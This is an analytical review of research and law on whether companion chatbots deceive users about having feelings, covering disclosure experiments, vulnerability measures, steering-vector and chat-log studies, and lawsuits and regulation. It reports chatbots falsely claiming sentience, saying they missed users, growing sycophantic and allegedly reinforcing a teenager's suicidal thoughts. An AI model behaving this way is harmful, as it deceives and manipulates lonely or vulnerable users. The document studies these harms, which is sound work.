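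Banks and Li tried to change belief directly, though over a much shorter time. Their 46 participants read a description of "Jackie", a Replika companion, and then chatted with it for 15 minutes. Half read that Jackie had social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it", and the other half that its warmth was "based on their deep mind and emotion". Afterwards, the second group rated Jackie higher on the kind of companionship that involves feeling in tune with someone. The description made no clear difference to whether participants expected Jackie to inspire or improve them.

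It is less clear whether the description changed what people believed. The group that read about a mindless program rated Jackie's capacity to feel 0.22 points lower than they had earlier rated that of AI in general, while the other group rated it 0.11 points higher. In such a small study, this difference could easily be due to chance. Many participants said they were unsure. People who already thought that AI could feel were more likely to see Jackie as someone they could feel in tune with, and loneliness made little difference to this link. The correlation doesn't show that the belief made Jackie more appealing.

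### What disclosure can correct

Disclosure means telling users, once or repeatedly, that they are talking to an AI system, and some laws now require it of companion apps. On its own, the sentence "You are talking to an AI" corrects only the belief that the chatbot is human. Most companion users don't hold that belief, though the sales experiment that Marchegiani cites suggests that the correction can matter a great deal to someone who does. The sentence doesn't address whether the companion feels anything or cares about the user, or who profits from the conversation.

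What people hear about a chatbot can nevertheless affect what they think it is capable of. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports this effect from an experiment on messages about language models. Its example messages include Replika's promise to be "always on your side" and a newspaper article about people who call Claude their best friend, so companies are not the only ones who encourage people to believe that a chatbot has a mind. If a few sentences can lead people to attribute more mental capacities to a chatbot, a few honest ones might have the opposite effect. Banks and Li's result also hints at this, although reading one description before a first meeting is very different from seeing a reminder in the middle of a two-year relationship.

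Where the disclosure appears also matters. Peters points out that Replika's maker markets the companion as one that "cares", but states on a help page that "Replika is not a sentient being". Users see the marketing before they install the app, but may never open the help section. Hwang and colleagues want reminders to appear within the conversation, particularly after emotionally intense exchanges, when users may be most likely to forget that they are talking to a chatbot. They admit that these reminders could weaken the intimacy users value.

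That may also be the worst moment to be told. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders can hurt some users, and the interviews in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* show how. One man said of his companion's reminders that "it feels really bad to suddenly realize" you are talking to an AI. When a woman confessed her love to a companion on DeepSeek, it gently told her for several days, "You should love someone in the real world". She felt rejected and begged it to stop. It eventually agreed to be her partner, so the reminders hurt her without preventing the relationship.

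The woman who doubted that her companion genuinely liked her had a similar experience without any reminder. Her doubts made her leave, but she missed having someone to share things with and soon went back. She compared the separation to coming off drugs. Knowing or suspecting the truth evidently did not end her attachment. Another participant, however, wanted help to limit her use and had started shutting her phone in a drawer when she should have been studying. These are a few people's memories, so they can't show how often reminders hurt or help.

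Banks and Li go further, arguing that if users are already sceptical, constant reminders may achieve little and may deprive some people of real support. They suggest that it could be better to leave users undecided about whether the AI has a mind. Their experiment can't support these conclusions on its own, since it included no reminders, measured no harm and had almost no companion users in it. Leaving users undecided is also different from letting a product push them toward one answer, as an app does when it says "I missed you" every evening, even if it never mentions consciousness.

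A company could avoid the dispute over machine feelings by disclosing facts that are easier to check. For example, "This app did not run between your messages" is true of many companions, and anyone with access to the software can verify it. If the app did not run, the companion could not have spent three days thinking about a user's interview. The company could also disclose that staff may read the chat, or that it earns more when users stay longer. These notices would address beliefs that the standard AI label does not.

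An experiment with established users could compare these options. One group would get no reminder, another the usual AI label, and a third the specific facts. Before and after, all three groups would rate how likely it was that their companion had missed them. If most users began at around 5% and none of the notices changed that, the make-believe view would gain support, even if people complained about the interruption. If they began at 40% and the facts brought them down to 10%, many had held a false belief that the company could have corrected. To show that the product caused the belief, researchers would also have to randomly assign new users to versions with and without lines such as "I missed you". If the design view is right, belief should grow faster among users who see those lines. If it grew just as fast in both groups, most of the belief would be coming from the users themselves.

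Distress at a reminder would be the hardest result to interpret. A user who has just learned that her companion's affection was scripted may be upset, but so may one who knew all along and disliked the interruption, as a filmgoer does when the lights come on halfway through. It would help to ask users the week before the reminder and again the next day whether the chatbot misses them when they are away, because those who already knew would give the same answer both times.

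## Whether vulnerable users are deceived more, and how to separate the three sources

Companion chatbots may deceive vulnerable users more than others, or they may deceive them no more but harm them more. Most studies don't show which is true because they measure attachment, dependence or distress rather than what users believe, so there is much more evidence about which users are harmed than about which are deceived.

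Lonely users may be more likely to believe that a companion chatbot is conscious. They tend to anthropomorphise more, and Peters argues that the comfort people get from a companion can give them a motive to believe this. But Peters adds that people may not always need the belief to get the benefit. If a lonely man feels better after an evening's chat whether or not he thinks the chatbot is conscious, he has little reason to persuade himself that it is.

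### How researchers measure vulnerability

Researchers usually measure loneliness with a questionnaire. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an eight-item scale, and their 981 participants averaged 2.22 out of 4. Researchers need to ask about social support separately, since someone can see her family every day and still feel alone. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) therefore used separate scales for loneliness and social connectedness in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

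Attachment anxiety is a fear of rejection combined with a strong wish for closeness. The survey described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* measured both. Fang and colleagues instead measured the general tendency to become attached to others. Someone can attach easily without worrying much about rejection, so a finding about one trait may not hold for the other.

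*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item scale of attachment to an AI system, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 people. The scale covers closeness to the AI, using it in place of human contact, and moral consideration for it. A high score may be the result of months with a companion chatbot, so it can't show how vulnerable the person was when they started using it.

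Delusion-proneness is the hardest of these traits to measure. Clinicians have rating scales for psychosis, but these describe the symptoms of people who are already unwell. To measure proneness, researchers would have to ask people about milder unusual beliefs before they started using a chatbot. They would also have to omit any question about whether computers influence a person's thoughts, because a companion user could truthfully say yes.

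Two studies found differences by age, but neither finding shows whether younger or older people are easier to deceive. In Kirk and colleagues' sample of British adults, the odds of having used AI for company or emotional support fell by about 2% with each year of age. At that rate, a 50-year-old's odds are a little over half those of a 20-year-old. Fang and colleagues found that older participants were more likely to be emotionally dependent on the chatbot after four weeks. These findings are compatible because the first is about who seeks out a chatbot and the second is about what happens to people asked to use one.

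### Harm without a false belief

A member of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners said they felt anxious whenever they were offline because they missed their AI boyfriend. They also felt bad while chatting with him, "because they're fake". This person is suffering but doesn't seem to be mistaken about what the companion is.

Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) quote the post in *Frictionless Love*, a study of 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. They extracted 8,207 interactions with companions, sorted them by the role each companion played, and looked for signs of addiction. They found disruption to users' lives more often with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%) than with romantic partners. If false beliefs about love were the main cause of harm, one would expect to find the most disruption with romantic companions. The researchers inferred these signs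 from the posts and diagnosed nobody, so the percentages are only rough.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users' bonds with companions meet the four usual criteria for attachment, none of which requires a false belief. Users try to stay close to the companion, are distressed when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and may draw confidence from it in the rest of their lives. De Freitas calls the evidence for this last criterion the most tentative. In one survey De Freitas cites, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a beloved pet.

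De Freitas suggests that vulnerability could also matter when a companion appears distressed. This may prompt users to look after it, and older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to care for may respond most strongly. Such a user might stay because she believes the companion is suffering, or because she finds it hard to ignore anything that sounds unhappy. A study that recorded only how long she stayed could not distinguish between these reasons.

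Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes work that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment plus difficulty stopping. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that many scales of "AI dependence" are adapted from scales for social media or smartphone addiction, and that some may confuse emotional with practical dependence. Someone who can't write a report without ChatGPT might score highly on such a scale without feeling attached to it. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for people who cannot adapt when a particular AI relationship changes, but presents it as an idea to test, not an established syndrome. A high dependence score is therefore weak evidence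 of addiction and even weaker evidence of deception.

The same companion can also affect people differently depending on how they already felt. Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI and concluded that identical systems intensified users' existing emotional states, with good, neutral or bad results, which they call the "AI Amplifier Effect". This effect concerns users' feelings and lives, and could occur even if all 30 held the same beliefs about their companions.

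### Two four-week trials

Fang and colleagues, who work at MIT and OpenAI, asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28.

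After the researchers adjusted for initial loneliness, people with a stronger tendency to become attached were lonelier at the end of the month (β = 0.11). People who had used companion apps before were more dependent on the chatbot (β = 0.12). However, the researchers describe these analyses as exploratory, and the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

The trial provides little evidence about false belief. The closest measure was a set of questions at the end about whether the chatbot was affected by the user's emotions and shared them. People who thought so were slightly more dependent (β = 0.04). The researchers used this perception to help explain dependence. Testing whether vulnerable people are deceived more would instead require checking whether lonely or anxious participants were more likely to have the perception.

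Text produced more emotional conversation than either voice, even though a voice is more humanlike. Fang and colleagues suggest that text may leave users free to imagine whatever voice and personality suits them. If so, removing a humanlike feature from a chatbot's design can lead users to imagine more of its human qualities themselves.

Kirk and colleagues varied the design more directly and also measured belief. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that pushes a language model's internal state toward a certain kind of behaviour. While the model, Llama 3.1, was reading and writing, they added a multiple of this vector:

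new internal state = old internal state + λ × *v*

At λ = 1, the most relationship-seeking setting, the chatbot joked, disclosed things about itself, simulated emotion and claimed to have lived experiences. At λ = 0 it behaved as usual, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. This method lets researchers vary relationship-seeking by degree. It also makes it harder for participants to talk the chatbot out of its assigned manner than when a written instruction sets the tone.

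In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people talked to one once and answered questions a month later. The researchers asked both groups whether AI assistants are actually conscious, feel emotions, are aware of themselves, and are pleased by thanks or hurt by insults. After four weeks, people with a relationship-seeking version scored 4.93 points higher on a 100-point scale of these beliefs than people with a cold one. After a single session, the difference was 0.88 points, which could easily be chance. Most participants did not think AI was conscious.

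This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's design can change what people believe about its inner life. But the 4.93-point gap is between a warm chatbot and one that the researchers had made unusually cold. Participants were asked about consciousness only at the end, so some of the gap may come from the cold version lowering their belief. The questions were also about AI assistants in general, so a participant could have thought her own chatbot was an exception.

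Besides differing in their claims to have feelings, the relationship-seeking versions were more sycophantic. In tests before the trial, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than participants encountered. A participant who wondered aloud whether the chatbot was conscious might therefore have been persuaded by its agreement, its warmth or its stories about itself, and the trial can't separate these influences.

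Participants were most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot and less attached to the most extreme one, but their belief in AI consciousness was stronger the more relationship-seeking the chatbot was. Although the relationship-seeking versions changed this belief, they had no measurable effect on participants' emotional and social health over the month.

About 23% of participants became sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, a sign of a subtler harm. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. When emotional topics were added to the comparison, the estimate was one for every 11.

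The trial comes close to answering the question about vulnerable users. The researchers measured loneliness, social contact, anxiety and depression beforehand, varied the design at random and asked about belief afterwards. Their main results average over all participants, but the same data could show whether the 4.93-point effect was larger among the loneliest. But few people in a general sample are severely isolated, so this check might miss an effect in the people critics worry about most.

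### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the other extreme, using chat logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, many of them through a support group. Because the logs contained 391,562 messages, the researchers had a language model label them using 28 codes, such as whether the user showed delusional thinking. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time.

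All 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it was. The model classified 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as making or implying that claim. These figures are far higher than one would expect from ordinary users. But the researchers had excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, and treating the chatbot as sentient was one of the signs, so the 19 out of 19 is partly a result of how they chose the logs. Some of the other counts are uncertain too. The paper reports in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot and in another that 15 did.

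The study describes in detail how false beliefs appear in conversation, but it can't show that vulnerable people are more likely to form them. Only four users gave any demographic information, and the researchers had no measure of how lonely or delusion-prone anyone was before the conversations began. They also had no logs from similar people who were not harmed.

A larger collection has the same difficulty. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 reports of harm, some of them second-hand, and finds delusions in 102. It also records what users were like beforehand. If half of the deluded users had been lonely, that would suggest loneliness raises the risk of delusions if a tenth of all chatbot users were lonely, but not if half were. Reports of harm don't show how common loneliness is among all users. People who look back on a crisis may also remember more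 loneliness than they would have reported at the time.

*DelusionEval* (2026) uses such logs to separate the chatbot's contribution from the user's. The researchers took transcripts from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, cut them into 677 conversation histories, and had current models write the next reply to each. Since every model received the same histories, consistent differences between the replies had to come from the models. The current models still showed behaviours typical of these spirals. But this tests only the chatbot's half of the conversation. The logs can't show what a user would have believed after reading a different reply, because the user's next message answered the original one.

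### Why correlations mislead

Surveys of companion users often find that use, loneliness and attachment are correlated. In *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, a study of long-term users in mainland China, people who used their companion more often were also more attached to it (β = 0.438). Frequent use may make people attached, or attachment may make them use the app more. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* makes the general point that surveying long-term users once does not make a study longitudinal. A statistical model of data from a single survey also cannot show which of two things came first.

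Lonely people may also be more likely to download a companion. A survey of users would then find many lonely people even if the app had never made anyone lonelier. Because so many users were lonely, many of the believers would be lonely too, even if loneliness had no effect on belief.

Heavy use may in turn deepen loneliness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers by Dong and colleagues, which found that chatbot use and loneliness each increased the other. Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, after adjusting for loneliness at the start. But participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, so someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more.

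Another problem with comparing what users read and what they believe is that users who already believe a chatbot has feelings prompt it to claim them more often. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. After a user treated it as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely. A user who already thinks her companion loves her will say so, and the companion will tend to say that it does. Researchers who counted such claims in chat logs would find that believers had read more of them, even if the claims had never convinced anyone.

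Moore and colleagues' data also leave the direction of influence unclear. A user's romantic message may have followed days of affectionate messages from the chatbot. The logs are consistent with a loop in which the user and the chatbot encourage each other, but we can't tell from them how much of the user's belief would have developed without the chatbot's encouragement.

### Studies that measure two sources at once

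*I love you, my AI companion! Do you?* (Ng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 527 users of companion apps in October 2024 about "sweet deception", meaning affectionate but deceptive messages that build an emotional bond. Five questions covered lies, exaggerations, half-truths, secrets and diversions. The survey also measured users' attachment to their companions and their social well-being (the quality of their relationships with other people and their community).

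Users who were more attached reported better social well-being (β = 0.142), and the link was stronger among those who noticed more sweet deception (interaction = 0.194). If the researchers standardised the variables, as is usual with their method, the coefficient is about 0.34 for users who noticed one standard deviation more sweet deception than average and about −0.05 for those who noticed one standard deviation less. On these figures, attachment went with well-being only for users who noticed a fair amount of sweet deception. However, the researchers write in their discussion section that sweet deception did *not* affect this link, which contradicts their own results, so it would be unwise to rely on the finding.

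The survey also has a deeper problem as a study of deception, because users can report that a companion exaggerates its affection only if they have seen through the exaggeration. Those who believe every word will report no deception, so the most thoroughly deceived users might score lowest. Ng and colleagues point out that sweet words may please users who know they are not entirely genuine. That is possible, but if so, the survey is more relevant to make-believe than to false belief.

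The survey that PsyPost reports comes closer, because it measured both a vulnerability (attachment anxiety) and something like a belief (the tendency to see AI as human, including agreement with "I think AI is alive"). It also measured participants' emotional bond with AI. People with more attachment anxiety had stronger bonds, particularly if they also tended to see AI as human. This suggests that vulnerability and belief may be worse in combination. But the researchers used belief to explain the bond, and their finding doesn't show that anxious people are more likely than others to think AI is alive. They also surveyed participants only once.

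In the three-week Replika trial, which De Freitas also discusses, participants who wanted more social connection anthropomorphised the chatbot more. This is some of the most direct evidence that people with a greater need for connection tend to attribute more of a mind to a chatbot, though they may also differ from other people in other ways.

In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) show how a trial can take vulnerability into account. They compared an AI therapy tool, group therapy and a waiting list among 977 students over 12 weeks, and examined whether attachment, loneliness and social support changed the results. The AI tool reduced anxiety more than either alternative. The trial measured symptoms and well-being, but researchers could use the same approach with belief as the outcome.

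| Study | Measured vulnerability | Varied the design at random | Measured false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Yes, mostly at the start | Yes: voice and topic | Barely: whether the chatbot shared the user's emotions |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes, at the start | Yes: relationship-seeking | Yes: whether AI is conscious and has feelings |
| Moore and colleagues | No | No | Inferred from users' messages |
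| Ng and colleagues | Attachment to the companion, at one time | No | No: deception that users had noticed |
| PsyPost | Attachment anxiety, at one time | No | Partly: "I think AI is alive" |
| Shoshani and colleagues | Yes | AI tool, group therapy or waiting list | No: symptoms and well-being |

Whether AI can have feelings is still disputed, so even Kirk and colleagues' measure strictly shows a change in belief, not an increase in error.

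### Splitting a gap between two groups

Even if researchers measured all three sources well and found more false beliefs among lonely users, they would still have to work out how much of the difference arose because lonely users encountered more deceptive design features and how much because they were easier to convince.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people use the same companion app. People in group A have plenty of company, and people in group B are lonely. A user counts as exposed if the companion regularly says it misses her. The false belief is that it really does miss her.

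| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share exposed | 40% | 70% |
| Believers among the exposed | 10% | 20% |
| Believers among the rest | 4% | 6% |
| Believers per 1,000 users | 64 | 158 |

In group A, 40 of the 400 exposed people believe, as do 24 of the other 600, for a total of 64. In group B, 140 of the 700 exposed people believe, as do 18 of the other 300, for a total of 158, which is 94 more than in group A.

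To find the part due to exposure, take the difference in exposure between the groups and multiply it by the average effect of being exposed. That effect is 6 percentage points in group A and 14 in group B, so the average is 10:

exposure: (0.70 − 0.40) × 0.10 = 0.030, or 30 people per 1,000

To find the part due to susceptibility, take the differences in belief between people with the same exposure and weight them by the average shares of exposed and unexposed people, which are 55% and 45%:

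susceptibility: 0.55 × (0.20 − 0.10) + 0.45 × (0.06 − 0.04) = 0.064, or 64 people per 1,000

Together they make up the gap of 94. How the gap is divided depends on the choice to use averages. With group A's belief rates, the extra exposure would account for only 18 people, and with group B's it would account for 42. The figures differ by 24 because the same extra exposure deceives more people when they are easier to convince. Averaging assigns half of those 24 people to each cause.

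The company is responsible for more than 30 of the 94. If it removed the line and everyone's rate of belief fell to that of the unexposed people in their group, group A would have 40 believers and group B would have 60, so the gap would shrink from 94 to 20. Most of what the calculation attributes to susceptibility is susceptibility to the line, which has no effect if nobody hears it.

The same numbers give a rough idea of all three sources. In group A, 40 users would still believe without this line, because of their own thinking or other features of the app, and the line adds 24 more. In group B, 60 would still believe without the line, and it adds 98. Vulnerability shows up as both a slightly higher starting level and a much larger response to the design.

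All of this assumes that, within each group, exposed and unexposed users would believe at the same rate if they heard the same things. In a real app they probably wouldn't, because a user who already believes that her companion misses her is more likely to ask about it and hear that it does. Some of the 14-point effect in group B would then come from belief causing exposure. Researchers can't detect this from the arithmetic, so they need to control who hears the line.

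### An experiment with vulnerable users

The researchers would measure loneliness, attachment anxiety, social support and delusion-proneness, and recruit enough people with high and low scores to compare them. Within each group, they would randomly assign people to a companion that says "I missed you" or to an equally warm one that does not. Kirk and colleagues changed warmth and claims of feeling at the same time, so keeping warmth constant would show what the claims add. A third, plainer version could show what warmth does by itself.

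The main outcome is belief, which the researchers would measure before, during and after the trial, using questions and choices that distinguish it from make-believe. They would record distress, sleep and contact with friends separately. They might then find that a companion deceives lonely and contented users equally but harms only the lonely ones, or the reverse.

Researchers would also save the chat logs to check how often each companion claimed to have feelings. But they should compare participants by the version they were assigned, not by the number of claims they read, because people who believe the companion has feelings would prompt more claims. The honest version would need training to answer truthfully when a user asks whether it missed her. Otherwise, the two versions would become more alike the more users asked.

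Comparing the effect on two groups takes many more people than finding an average effect. In the invented example, the line raises belief by 14 points among lonely users and 6 points among the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need about 420 people in each of the four combinations of group and version, or roughly 1,700 altogether. About 270 in total would be enough to detect the line's average effect. A trial as large as Kirk and colleagues' could therefore detect the difference between groups, but many smaller studies could find no difference between lonely and contented users because they had too few of either.

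The ethical difficulty is that half of the participants would get a companion designed to say things that might deceive them, and some would be included because they are easy to deceive. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* adds that participants may become attached to a chatbot that researchers provide and may grieve when the study ends.

The researchers could reduce the risk by removing claims instead of adding them. They could recruit lonely people who already use a companion that says it misses them, and give half of them a version that no longer says this. Nobody would hear more false claims than before. To avoid causing grief with a sudden change, the researchers should keep the companion's name, memories and affectionate tone, and could phase out the claims over a couple of weeks. People new to companions could still join a trial that adds claims, if they were not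 in crisis and the trial was short.

Participants would have to consent to the study without learning so much that their answers became meaningless. The researchers could tell everyone that the companion is software, that some versions say untrue things about themselves, and that they will explain which ones at the end. That warning would probably weaken the effect in both versions, but any remaining difference would be more convincing.

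Other safeguards could be modelled on Kirk and colleagues' trial. Participants could press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation, which ended the session and alerted the researchers. They also received educational material every week and, at the end, an explanation of the study and advice about relationships with AI. A trial with more vulnerable people would also need someone to contact participants who became distressed, and a rule for stopping early if one version was doing harm. Participants should be able to keep the honest companion for a while after the study, so that they don't lose it suddenly. The researchers should also ask about belief again a month later, because participants may accept the explanation on the last day but later return to their earlier beliefs.

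Such a trial should exclude children, people with psychosis and anyone who can't give informed consent. Some of the people most at risk are in these groups, and researchers could learn more about them from changes that companies make anyway. De Freitas describes how he and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after Replika removed erotic role-play. If a company stopped its companions from claiming to miss people, researchers could similarly compare users' beliefs before and after, provided they had started asking about those beliefs before the change.

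## Who answers for the deception in law

Courts and legislators have had to assign responsibility without waiting for such a trial. If the product's design deceives users, the company should be responsible, as a carmaker is for faulty brakes. If users deceive themselves, the company may owe them little beyond accurate information. If most users know they are engaging in make-believe, an adult who chose to take part has little to complain about. And if deception depends on vulnerability, some users need protection that others don't. Current laws draw on all four views, sometimes within one statute.

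### Product liability: Garcia and Raine

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. Her complaint alleged that an emotionally manipulative, humanlike chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). She argued that the app was a defective product, pointing to characters that insisted they were real people and to the lack of effective age checks.

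Product liability fits the view that the deception comes from product design, because a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design without intending harm. But this area of law developed around physical goods, and American courts have been reluctant to extend it to words. In 1991 an appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to two readers who became seriously ill after relying on it.

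On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in its conversations. She also let a claim under Florida's deceptive trade practices law continue. A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the app was defective or that it had deceived Setzer. No jury will decide either question, because the parties settled. Jones reports that the case ended in October 2026.

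It is hard to say whether "I missed you" would count as design or expression under Conway's distinction. An age check is clearly part of the app's design. The message itself is expression, but a training reward that favours long conversations, and so makes the message more common, looks like design. A future plaintiff might therefore do better to challenge the reward than the message.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine also blame the product's design, citing ChatGPT's memory, its humanlike manner and its tendency to agree with him. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

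Neither family's product claims depend on showing that the child held a false belief. Under product liability, a chatbot that isolates a teenager could be defective even if the teenager knows exactly what it is. But a companion could convince thousands of contented adults that it loves them without causing an injury that a court would compensate, so product liability misses much deception that does no obvious harm. It also usually applies only after something terrible has happened.

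State consumer protection law addresses deception more directly, since it forbids deceptive practices in themselves. In a complaint filed in January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General accused Character Technologies and its two founders of "unfair, deceptive, and dangerous acts and practices". Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the case as the first state action against an AI chatbot and lists humanlike design among the lawsuit's targets.

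### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows regulators to act on a design before it injures anyone. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

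A user who leaves her friends early because she thinks her companion chatbot is lonely has made a decision based on a false belief, but one lost evening is hardly significant harm. A regulator would have a much better case if the same chatbot kept thousands of people at home for a year. Ordinary affectionate messages probably fall below the threshold for significant harm.

The word "purposefully" could also make the ban harder to apply. The ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not the objective, and according to the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm. It is less clear how a purpose requirement applies to a plea that a model learned from preference training. A regulator would find it easier to show purpose if the company had tested the plea and kept it.

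### What companies must disclose

Disclosure laws address what users believe. Three of them apply to companion chatbots in large markets. New York's companion law has been in force since November 2025. Most of the substantive provisions of California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026, according to *AI chatbots face rising legal and legislative scrutiny* (2026). Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to chatbots since August 2026.

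| Law | When the duty applies | What the company must tell the user | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, all users | If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | It is artificially generated and not human | No fixed interval |
| California, users the company knows are minors | Always | It is AI, with a reminder to take a break | The reminder at least every three hours of continuing use |
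| New York | Always | The user is not communicating with a human | At the start, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours of continuing use |
| EU, Article 50 | Unless it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person | The user is interacting with an AI system | By the first interaction |

A woman in New York who talks to her companion chatbot for an hour every evening should see about 365 notices a year that it is not human, but never the three-hour reminder. In California, an adult with the same habit might see no notices, because an app marketed as an AI girlfriend is unlikely to make a reasonable person think the chatbot is human. The EU's exception for obvious cases could have a similar result.

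These notices address only the belief that a human is typing, so a company can comply fully while its companion says "I missed you" directly below the notice. California and New York also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and California lets people injured by a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The notices might still help someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who thought he was writing to a woman. But Meta had already shown him an AI label, and his conversation was so short that a reminder every three hours could easily have come too late.

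### Children and other vulnerable users

California's extra duties to minors apply only when the company knows the user is a minor. The company must then give the reminders and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for the minor or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A 12-year-old who enters a false birth year gets the adult version unless something else reveals her age. Better age checks would prevent much of this, but adults would then have to prove their age before discussing their private lives with the app, which creates another privacy risk.

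Character.AI went further than California required. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a step the company called "extraordinary" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). This ban also depended on identifying which users were minors.

Article 5 of the AI Act contains a second ban, on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It has the same significant-harm threshold but doesn't require a deceptive technique, so it could cover a companion that pressures a confused user without telling him anything false. The list doesn't include loneliness or grief. A 45-year-old widower with a job and good health might be as easy to mislead as anyone, but he would probably have to rely on the general ban.

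Italy's data protection authority used a different law against Replika. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the app's maker, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, in part because the company had lacked a valid legal basis for processing the data and had no effective age check. Data protection law let the authority act without proving that Replika had deceived anyone, but Luka could also fix those violations without changing what the companion says.

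The US Federal Trade Commission has so far only sought information from companies that offer companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven of them, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The companies must answer, but the orders don't accuse them of anything. The answers could include internal records that outside researchers lack. The commission can also sue over a deceptive practice without proving intent, if the practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to them.

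### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company sell its assets under court supervision, on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Litigation and a product that was expensive to run therefore both contributed to the collapse.

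Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they would want from any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) gives a detailed account of their notice. They asked for:

- age checks that don't rely only on the birth date a user enters, and limits on open-ended chats with minors;
- removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers;
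- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human;
- no training on chats beyond what users and parents had validly agreed to;
- a chance for every user to delete their data before a sale.

The states pointed out that the company's ban on open-ended chat for minors was voluntary, so a buyer could reverse it. They had tried and failed to agree on terms with the company before the bankruptcy.

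A template contract that the company filed on 5 November included none of the states' conditions, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The opening bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when the company selected it. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The signed contract called for a court order that would let users' chats be transferred without further consent and free the buyer from liability for earlier "user interactions". Rijo (2026) adds in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the company's assurances about privacy and minors would lapse when the sale closed.

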